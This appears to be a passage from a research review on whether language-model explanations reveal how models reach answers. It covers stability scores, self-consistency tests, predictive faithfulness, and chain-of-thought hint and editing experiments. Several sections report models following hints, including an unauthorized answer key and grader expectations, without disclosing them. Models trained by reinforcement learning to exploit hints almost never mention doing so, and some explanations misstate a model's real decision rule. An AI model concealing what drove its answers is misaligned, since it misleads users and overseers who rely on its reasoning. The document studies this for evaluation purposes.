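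Measures like these will probably catch some lucky answers and miss others. If a model treats a triangle as equilateral because that is the obvious shortcut, it may do so in every sample and score as perfectly stable. The measures seem more likely to catch a miracle step, because the confused steps before the memorized answer may differ each time. Neither Mang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report whether the same fault recurred across samples, so their results don't show how many lucky answers a stability score could find.

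### Weighing explanations by their fit to the question

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, call their method "stable explanations", though it never compares one explanation with another. It gives a confidence score for each option of a multiple-choice question in four steps:

1. The model writes several explanations for the question, five in the main experiments.
2. The model reads each explanation alongside the question and judges whether the explanation follows from it. The probability it gives is that explanation's weight, ρ.
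3. The model reads the question followed by the explanation, and the program records the probability it assigns to each option.
4. The program averages these probabilities, counting each explanation in proportion to its weight.

For option a, question q and explanations e₁ to e_N, the confidence is

p(a | q) = Σ ρₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σ ρₙ

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and give option X probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The confidence in X is (0.72 + 0.42 + 0.01)/1.6, or 0.72. An unweighted average would give 0.53, because the poorly fitting third explanation would count as much as the others.

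The weights are meant to discount explanations that push the model toward an answer without explaining it, such as Becker and Soatto's example, "the answer is always (a)". Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 write explanations for right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Both kinds of explanation were about equally likely as text, but the weights separated them better because some explanations of wrong answers scored very low.

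The table compares the method's AUROC with that of plain answer agreement, using five samples for each.

| Question set | GPT-3.5, answer agreement | GPT-3.5, stable explanations | GPT-4-turbo, answer agreement | GPT-4-turbo, stable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.734 | 0.875 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.805 | 0.853 | 0.794 | 0.948 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.830 | 0.818 |
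| Professional law | 0.751 | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.782 |
| Conceptual physics | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.877 | 0.870 |
| Average | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.859 |

GPT-4-turbo's gain came almost entirely from the first two sets. On medicine, law and physics, the two methods were about equal. A second version of the method, which asks for step-by-step explanations, had nearly the same averages (0.802 and 0.852) but very different results on particular subjects. For GPT-4-turbo, it raised the AUROC on medicine to 0.908 and lowered it on law to 0.713, and a user could not have known in advance which version to choose.

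Becker and Soatto also tested the two main parts of their method separately on GPT-3.5. Counting one vote per sample but weighting the votes by fit gave an average AUROC of 0.767, lower than plain agreement. Averaging the answer probabilities with equal weights gave 0.805, and combining the two gave 0.811. The combined figure is higher than the average in the table because it uses the step-by-step version for law. Most of the improvement therefore comes from recording how strongly each explanation supports each option, and little comes from weighting the explanations by fit.

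Part of that gain may come from breaking ties. Agreement among five samples can take only a few values, so many questions get the same score, especially 100 percent, and agreement can't rank right answers above wrong ones with the same score. Probabilities vary continuously, so they can separate these answers. A fairer comparison would measure answer agreement over many more samples.

### Merging the steps of several models

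*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement on individual steps to help choose the answer. Four small open models each write three solutions to a question. A larger model breaks the twelve solutions into steps and records which steps support which. A program then merges equivalent steps and gives each one a weight. A basic fact's weight is the share of solutions that state it. A conclusion's weight is the share of solutions that state it, multiplied by the average weight of the steps supporting it. If different solutions support a conclusion in different ways, the program uses the strongest support.

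Suppose 8 of 12 solutions include a conclusion that rests on two facts, one of which appears in 9 solutions and the other in 3. The facts have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5. The conclusion appears in 0.67 of the solutions, so its weight is 0.67 × 0.5, or 0.33. The program chooses the final answer with the highest weight.

| Benchmark | Merged steps | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SARA (US tax law) | 86.8% | 85.9% |
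| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| MedBullets (clinical cases) | 69.6% | 67.7% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| MuSR, object placements | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| All questions | 69.4% | 69.0% |

The method did not beat voting on FOLIO or on two of the three MuSR sets, which ask questions about long stories. Over three runs of every question, it was right and the vote wrong 110 times, and the reverse happened 91 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did better on the three sets that require expert knowledge, where Parulekar and colleagues found that correct solutions tend to cite the same facts and rules. Correct solutions to the MuSR questions took more varied routes. On FOLIO, the method did worst when the right answer was "uncertain", which a solver can justify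 in many ways. As in the example of the baker's trays, requiring the reasons to match penalizes sound solutions that reason differently.

Parulekar and colleagues also looked at the 5.3 percent of questions where the vote was tied between the leading answers. Choosing the answer with better-supported steps was right 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for choosing at random among the tied answers. In one tax case, six solutions reached the right answer and six reached the wrong one. The decisive step toward the wrong answer was a miscalculated percentage that only two solutions stated.

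Because tied answers have equal numbers of votes, this result suggests that reasons carry some information that vote counts don't capture. But the margin of error on the 8.5-point advantage runs from almost nothing to about 17 points, and the result concerns questions on which the models visibly disagree. A user worried about stable errors needs to know whether a unanimous answer is more likely to be right when the reasons match too. Tanneru and colleagues, Da and colleagues, and Becker and Soatto all let answer agreement vary, so their results can't settle this. A direct test would take only questions with unanimous answers and compute the AUROC of explanation stability among them. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that comparing the reasons adds nothing to counting the answers.

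The merged steps may be more useful to readers than to the program that picks the answer. In another tax case, eight of twelve solutions mistook Alice for the taxpayer and reached the wrong answer, while the other four correctly identified her as the daughter of Bob's brother. The merged graph shows both arguments and the step where they diverge. Eighteen students looked for the central step behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. They were right 82 percent of the time with either the graphs or the twelve raw solutions, but the graphs cut the median time per question from 5.1 minutes to 3.4. The study did not measure whether the graphs helped students notice wrong answers.

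Merging uses about four times as many tokens as voting and depends heavily on the model that extracts the steps. With a weaker extractor, accuracy fell from 69.9 to 68.3 percent, below the 68.9 percent that voting achieved. People who checked pairs of merged steps judged 83 percent of them to be equivalent. If several models share a misconception, the steps that express it gain weight like any others.

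### When one model reads another's reasons

Parulekar and colleagues had each model work separately, but in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's chain of thought to others. They used five open reasoning models and 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. Before passing on a chain of thought, they had another model delete any statement of the final answer.

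When models were given the same reasoning, they agreed on the answer as much as 66 percent of the time, up from 25 percent. They converged on wrong answers as well as right ones. GPT-OSS-20B answered 43 percent of the questions correctly with its own reasoning, but only 24 percent with reasoning from a much weaker model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. But the weaker model's accuracy rose from 14 to 34 percent with reasoning from QwQ-32B.

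Training can make a model's explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning. Afterward, other models given its reasoning agreed with each other 39 percent of the time, up from 11 percent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. With a Llama model, both agreement and accuracy rose. If a second model sees the first model's reasons before answering, its agreement may only reflect their influence, so it is better to get its answer first.

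People may be influenced in the same way. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated explanations of the medical calculations for clarity and rated their own confidence that they had followed the reasoning. Explanations that led models to agree tended to get higher ratings, and ratings were more strongly linked to this agreement than to accuracy. The comparison is tentative because it covered only four sources of explanations. Many of the raters lacked the medical expertise to work the problems themselves, as people who rely on a model's explanation often do.

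## Testing an explanation against the model's other behaviour

A student who has memorized the definition of a haiku may still be unable to write one, so teachers also ask students to apply an idea, recognize examples of it and judge their own work by it. Researchers have given language models similar tests. A model may produce the same correct explanation in every sample because it has memorized the wording. Comparing the samples with each other would not reveal this, but the model's failure to use the explanation on other questions would show that it had only memorized it.

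### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, but when they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't. They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

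Their definition of potemkin understanding is based on how exams work. An interpretation of a concept is a rule f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct rule. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an examiner needs only a small set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody who misunderstands the concept in one of those ways would answer entirely correctly. Suppose the only mistake people made about haikus was to think that the lines have 5-8-5 syllables instead of 5-7-5. A single question, whether a particular 5-7-5 poem is a haiku, would then be a keystone. But a model might accept that poem and also accept a 5-8-5 poem. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its f differs from f* on other text.

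In the main experiment, the keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40 percent of the generation tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27 percent of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means guessing.

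Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, so this gap may not be peculiar to machines. A person who understood the concept wouldn't make some of the mistakes they report, but other tasks look hard for people too. For the psychology concepts, the models had to spot biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioral scientists supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define a bias would presumably miss cases of it in these posts. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

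The result matters for a user even if people have a similar gap. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose giving an agent credit for every question its stated procedure covers, which assumes that the agent would apply the procedure reliably. A correct definition from these models didn't justify that assumption. Requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition improved performance on further questions only modestly.

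### Questions drawn from the model's own explanation

Experts had to write or mark many of the tasks in that experiment. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, avoid this by having the model explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions and answers based on its explanation, and later answer the questions without seeing the explanation. They tested five models from 2024 on 280 concepts from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Each concept had five questions, and each question had three paraphrases.

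They found that the models could write detailed explanations and then miss questions about them, and they attribute this to limits in the models' knowledge and reasoning. But the model also writes the answer key, so the fault may lie in the explanation, the question or the final answer. If the explanation contains a mistake and the model later answers correctly, that answer is marked wrong. If the model repeats the mistake, it passes, so the test misses stable errors, just as resampling does.

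Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that these scores could rank models without an outside test. However, their correlation with the models' MMLU-Pro scores was only 0.36, so one set accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the other.

Their measure of stability across paraphrases also makes the models look steadier than they were. It equals 1 − (u − 1)/n, where u is the number of different answers a model gives to n versions of a question. With four versions, a model that gives four different answers still scores 0.25. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average of 0.85 means its answer changed on between 20 and 60 percent of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 0.97, which means its answer changed on between 4 and 12 percent.

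### Whether a model accepts its own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own work. They asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. A contradiction between the two replies, like conflicting answers to paraphrases, reveals an error without an answer key. In a related test, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked this answer wrong.

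The table converts the disagreement scores to plain percentages and sets them beside the failure rates from the generation task.

| Model | Failed when generating examples | Contradicted its own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 62% | 6.5% |

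The models that agreed with themselves did not generate good examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed least often but contradicted itself on nearly a third of its examples, while Qwen2-VL failed most often and rarely contradicted itself. Each failure rate comes from about 32 responses and could easily be off by 15 percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The pattern may arise because a model that misunderstands slant rhyme writes a bad example and then approves it because of the same misunderstanding.

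### Twelve tests of a model against itself

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, built a much larger set of such tests to study whether self-consistent models are more reliable. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from five benchmarks. For each question, the model first named the concept involved, such as Bayes' rule. It then produced something to a specification, and a separate call to the same model checked the result. There were 3,951 test runs covering 491 concepts.

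In two of the twelve tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question. For example, it might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" so that none of the original options is correct, and add "none of the above". It then has to solve the new question and choose that option. In six tests, the model gives examples, non-examples or properties of the concept, which it must then confirm. In the other four, it writes an answer using a specified kind of reasoning and has to recognize that reasoning when it sees the answer again.

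Some tests are easier to pass by luck, so Mancoridis and Hitzig correct the scores for chance:

score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of runs in which the model's judgment matched the specification, and c is the share expected from guessing. The value of c is 1/2 for yes-or-no judgments and 1/4 or 1/5 for the two rewriting tests, depending on the number of options. A score of 0 means the judgments matched as often as guessing would, and 1 means they always matched. The table gives the average results across all ten models for the four tests of reasoning.

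| What the model had to write | Recognized it afterward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |

The second row is some evidence that a model can catch its own lucky answers, although a deliberate error may be easier to spot than one the model makes unknowingly. The models did no better than chance at recognizing incomplete reasoning.

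A tendency to say yes could account for some of this agreement. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the reply that counts as consistent, even when the question is whether the reasoning is wrong. A model that answered yes to everything would score a perfect 1.0 on all ten. The chance correction doesn't remove this advantage, because it assumes a guesser says yes half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this bias.

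A "no" can also be the right judgment if the model failed to produce what the researchers asked for. The instructions for writing incomplete reasoning include a sample question asking which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime. The sample reply chooses 11 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this incomplete because it doesn't rule out divisibility by 5, among other checks. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the check is sufficient. A model that wrote something similar and then judged it complete would be marked inconsistent, even though its judgment would be defensible.

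### Consistency and clinical mistakes

To compare consistency with reliability, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of 215 mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations and that clinicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with ischemic heart disease mentions chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model discusses anxiety and advises emergency care only if certain warning signs appear, when it should have given urgent safety instructions first. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of these mistakes that the model repeated. They then fitted the equation

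log odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × consistency

where exam accuracy is the model's score on medical exam questions about the same concept. A positive β₂ means that more consistent models repeat more mistakes. The estimate was 1.116. If consistency is higher by 0.2, about one standard deviation, the odds of repeating a mistake are then about 1.25 times as high. A model that would otherwise repeat 30 percent of the mistakes would repeat about 35 percent.

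How strong the evidence is depends on how the analysis treats the models:

| Analysis | β₂ | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for similarities within each concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | below 0.000001 |
| Also allows for similarities within each model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| The same, without the incomplete-reasoning test | 0.617 | 0.521 | 0.236 |
| Compares concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

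The result looks almost certain in the first row because that analysis treats 440 combinations of model and concept as if they came from many different models. They apparently came from nine, since the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro from this part of the study. The second row accounts for repeated measurements of the same model, but its p-value relies on an approximation that works well only with many models. A t-test with eight degrees of freedom, the usual correction for nine models, raises the p-value to about 0.07, and using ten models instead makes almost no difference. Even the corrected p-value may overstate the evidence, because four of the nine models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and models from the same company may behave similarly.

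The result also depends heavily on the incomplete-reasoning test, which is the hardest to interpret. Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that this test resembles the clinical mistakes, many of which omit a warning or a follow-up step. That is plausible, but so are other explanations. A model that agrees too readily might approve its own work and also accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety. An older model such as GPT-4o might differ from newer ones in both consistency and clinical judgment, without either causing the other.

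Within each model, consistency on a concept did not predict how likely the model was to make mistakes on it. But each score for a model and concept averages at most twelve judgments, so noise could be hiding a real relationship.

It therefore remains unclear whether consistency makes models more vulnerable to mistakes. People who trust a model's check of its own work assume that more consistent models are safer, but the study found no sign of this.

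### Reasons that would support either answer

A reason can be true of the case and still fail to explain the answer. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is genuine and then why it is fake, citing the review's very positive language both times. A model could give this reason in every sample and have perfect explanation stability, but a reader still couldn't learn from it why the model chose one answer over the other.

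Their measure, PEX, records how much an explanation changes the model's own odds. For a question q, an answer a, the opposite answer ¬a and an explanation e,

PEX = ln [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − ln [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)]

Suppose a model gives a review an 80 percent chance of being genuine, and 90 percent after it reads an explanation. The odds rise from 4 to 9, so PEX is ln(9/4), or 0.81. The score is 0 if the explanation supports both answers equally, and negative if it supports the opposite answer more. PEX is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used earlier for witnesses, but here the evidence is the explanation, and the model's own probabilities determine how strong it is.

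Zhao and Daumé trained three small models to detect fake hotel and product reviews, then tested the models' explanations. PEX was below 0 for 62 percent of the explanations from Yi-1.5, 75 percent from Llama 2 and 86 percent from Mistral. Taken literally, a negative score means that the explanation supports the opposite answer, but the model may still strongly favor its original one. For example, if its confidence falls from 99 to 97 percent when an explanation is added to the prompt, PEX is −1.12. A model that is already this confident also has little room to become more so. The researchers had trained the models to classify reviews without explanations, so some of the negative scores may only reflect an unfamiliar prompt.

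The scores also depended on the prompt's format. Rank correlations between scores from different formats were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, so a score for a single explanation is not very dependable. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and currently works only for questions with two answers. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness, because a persuasive argument can raise the odds of an answer even if the model reached that answer in some other way.

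### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation reports how a model makes decisions, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps. They wanted a test that would still work on recent models, which seldom follow the misleading hints that earlier faithfulness tests relied on.

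In their design, the model under test answers a question and explains its answer. For instance, it decides whether a patient has heart disease from a description that includes age, type of chest pain and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and the description of another patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer for that patient, once with the explanation and once without. The gain is

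gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they lower accuracy. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a gain of 0.347.

The study covered 18 models, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of related questions from seven data sets on health, business and ethics. All the models had positive gains, from 11.0 percent for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models were not consistently better.

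Most of this benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference appeared in all five model families, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that another model's explanations lack. But a reader who finds an explanation useful may mostly be learning how models in general make predictions about heart disease.

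Explanations also reduced the predictors' bias towards expecting the answer to change. When the answer to the second question was the same, the three open predictors wrongly predicted a change 30 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation, and 15 to 20 percent with one. The two stronger predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were less biased and improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the open ones. Their gains on the normalized scale were still about 23 percent, so the bias doesn't account for the whole effect.

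These averages include some seriously misleading explanations. For 6 to 15 percent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Both models' explanations would have looked principled to someone who saw only the first case.

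Random variation in a model's answers limits how accurate such predictions can be. Mayne and colleagues resampled Qwen3-32B's answers and estimated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8 percent, compared with the 35.6 percent they measured. Most of the shortfall from 100 percent therefore comes from the explanations or the predictors. But each model explained each answer only once, so the study doesn't show whether explanations that recur across samples predict behaviour better than ones that don't.

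An earlier study, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), found that a model's explanations didn't help GPT-4 predict that model's answers. GPT-4 estimated how likely two small models were to answer yes to questions on twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and power seeking. It saw each model's answers to ten similar questions, with or without the model's explanations. Adding explanations left the average distance between predicted and actual probabilities, where 0 is perfect, at 0.10 for one model and raised it from 0.08 to 0.10 for the other. Three other kinds of explanation didn't reliably help either, and a smaller test with human predictors gave broadly the same result.

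GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model that followed a simple formula, then wrote accurate explanations of it. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when it was given a vague description, and to 0.16 when it was given the formula's actual weights. This suggests that the small models' explanations contained little that GPT-4 could use.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A predictor that has already been given ten answers has less to gain from explanations than one that has been given a single answer. The models in the 2023 study were also weak, and many of its questions concerned ethics. Mayne and colleagues found the smallest benefit on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on diabetes. Explanations from the two smallest Qwen3 models and all four Gemma 3 models made predictions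 on the moral dilemmas worse.

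## Changing the inputs or the reasoning to see what drives the answer

Mayne and colleagues changed features of a question to see whether a model's explanation would predict the new answer. The same kind of change can show what drove the original answer, including influences the explanation leaves out.

Suppose a model assesses loan applications and tends to reject people from one postcode, but always writes that the applicant's income is too low. Resampling the same application twenty times would give twenty rejections with the same stated reason, so the explanation would be stable but unfaithful. Comparing the samples can't reveal the postcode's influence, because the prompt and the model's weights are the same each time and the influence is equally strong in every sample. If someone changed only the postcode and the model then approved the loan, that would show that the postcode had affected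 the decision.

### Hints that change the answer

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes an early test of this kind, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They either arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A, or suggested an answer to the question. In Parcalabescu and Frank's simplified illustration, a model normally works out that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3, or 6. After a user suggests 3, the model writes that 3! is 3 and chooses that option. The explanation counts as unfaithful if it never mentions the suggestion.

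*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to apply the test to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

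Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Five of the hints were statements pointing to a wrong answer: a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note on what the automated grader expected, and an answer key obtained without authorization. These hints moved a model to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Young also used a second method, which accepted any mention of the hint found by a keyword search and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

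| Model | Disclosed the hint, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | By keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. Models disclosed the professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time when judged by Claude and 97.3 percent by the other method, presumably because many chains of thought mention the professor but include no statement that the model relied on the opinion. DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly twice the 39 percent reported in the 2025 study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of disclosure and updates to the model could explain the difference.

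Coincidental switches may distort the comparison between hints. Young ran each prompt once, and an unsure model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Models switched answers 186 times with the sixth hint, which only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. They switched 650 times with the hint about a supposed earlier answer, and disclosed that hint in 35.5 percent of those cases, the lowest rate for any of the five written hints. If 186 of those 650 switches were coincidences that no model could have disclosed, the rate among the rest would be about 50 percent. The same correction would raise the rate for the unauthorized answer key, the hint that models disclosed most often, only from 79 to 84 percent.

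A user who sees only the final reply will learn much less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final replies did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains and in none of its replies. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted hints in the reasoning itself. These changed the outputs, but the models seldom disclosed them, and disclosed the most extreme ones least.

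### Inserted words and longer explanations

Hints test only the influences a researcher thinks of. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, instead inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and tested 75 models from 13 families. In one example, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the task is to judge whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B assigned a 99.8 percent probability to the text leaving this open. When "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model assigned a 93.8 percent probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outside, and it didn't mention the added word that had changed its answer.

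The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions. But a model could get a perfect score by copying the whole question, which wouldn't show which words mattered. A better score also counts mentions of words that made no difference. The table gives made-up results for 1,000 insertions, of which 20 change the answer.

| | Brief explanations | Wordy explanations |
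|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing words mentioned | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless words mentioned | 98 of 980 | 490 of 980 |
| Simple score | 50% | 90% |
| Correlation between mention and effect | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The simple score favors wordy explanations, while the correlation favors brief ones because nearly all the insertions are harmless and it heavily penalizes mentioning harmless words. This imbalance is realistic, since on one of the three data sets only 1.4 percent of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Asking that model for concise explanations improved its correlation scores, but Siegel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the imbalance. They prefer the AUROC, where mentioning a word counts as predicting that it mattered, and they combine each model's results under five instructions about length.

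Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family on every measure. However, the questions concerned common sense, where there is little reason for an accurate model's explanation to conceal how it reached its answer. Siegel and colleagues warn that results on such questions could overstate how faithful explanations are when people would disapprove of the real reasons.

### What an omission means

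Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many explanations that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because an explanation can omit an influence and still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model can't be expected to report a cue it hasn't recognized.

If omissions come from compressing a long process into a short text, some samples should mention the hint even when others don't. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. If c of n samples mention it, that chance is

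1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma-3-4B was close to 0.9 with 16 samples. For two small Llama models, it stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an option, these three models hardly ever mentioned it, however many samples the researchers drew.

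Any nonzero rate of disclosure would produce the rise with more samples that Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign of incompleteness. A model that mentions the professor in a random 13 percent of samples has an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in 16. The model that judged the explanations was also unreliable. In the researchers' own check, only 36 percent of the disclosures it detected were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones.

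The experiment gives a user some reason to read several explanations, since one may include an influence that the others omit. But if an influence appears in none of them, that is weak evidence that it didn't affect the answer, as the metadata hints show.

A hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. To measure this, Zaman and Srivastava swapped chains of thought between prompts with and without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10 percent without the hint. If adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 25 percent, the direct effect is 15 points. If keeping the original prompt but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 10 to 40 percent, the indirect effect is 30 points.

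With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so the reasoning did affect the answer. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which suggests that the model took the answer from the metadata and then justified it. Some of the indirect effect may come from a closing sentence that names the answer, and these averages can't separate that from the influence of the argument.

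### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the chain of thought while keeping the question the same. They sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter model, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what remained. In a second test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

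In one problem, 30 percent of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of 7.2, which shows that its written reasoning affected its answer. The table shows how much the effect of such edits varied between question sets. The last two columns give the average share of edited chains that changed the answer.

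| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed when cut short | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the school science questions, the model could usually answer correctly before it wrote any reasoning. Its samples probably agreed most on questions like these, so when samples mostly agree on an answer, the reasoning may often have had little effect on it. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a model's answers can depend on its reasoning without being much more accurate for it.

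Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same extra room for computation but no content, and accuracy didn't improve over answering without reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from the meaning of the reasoning and not from information hidden in its exact wording.

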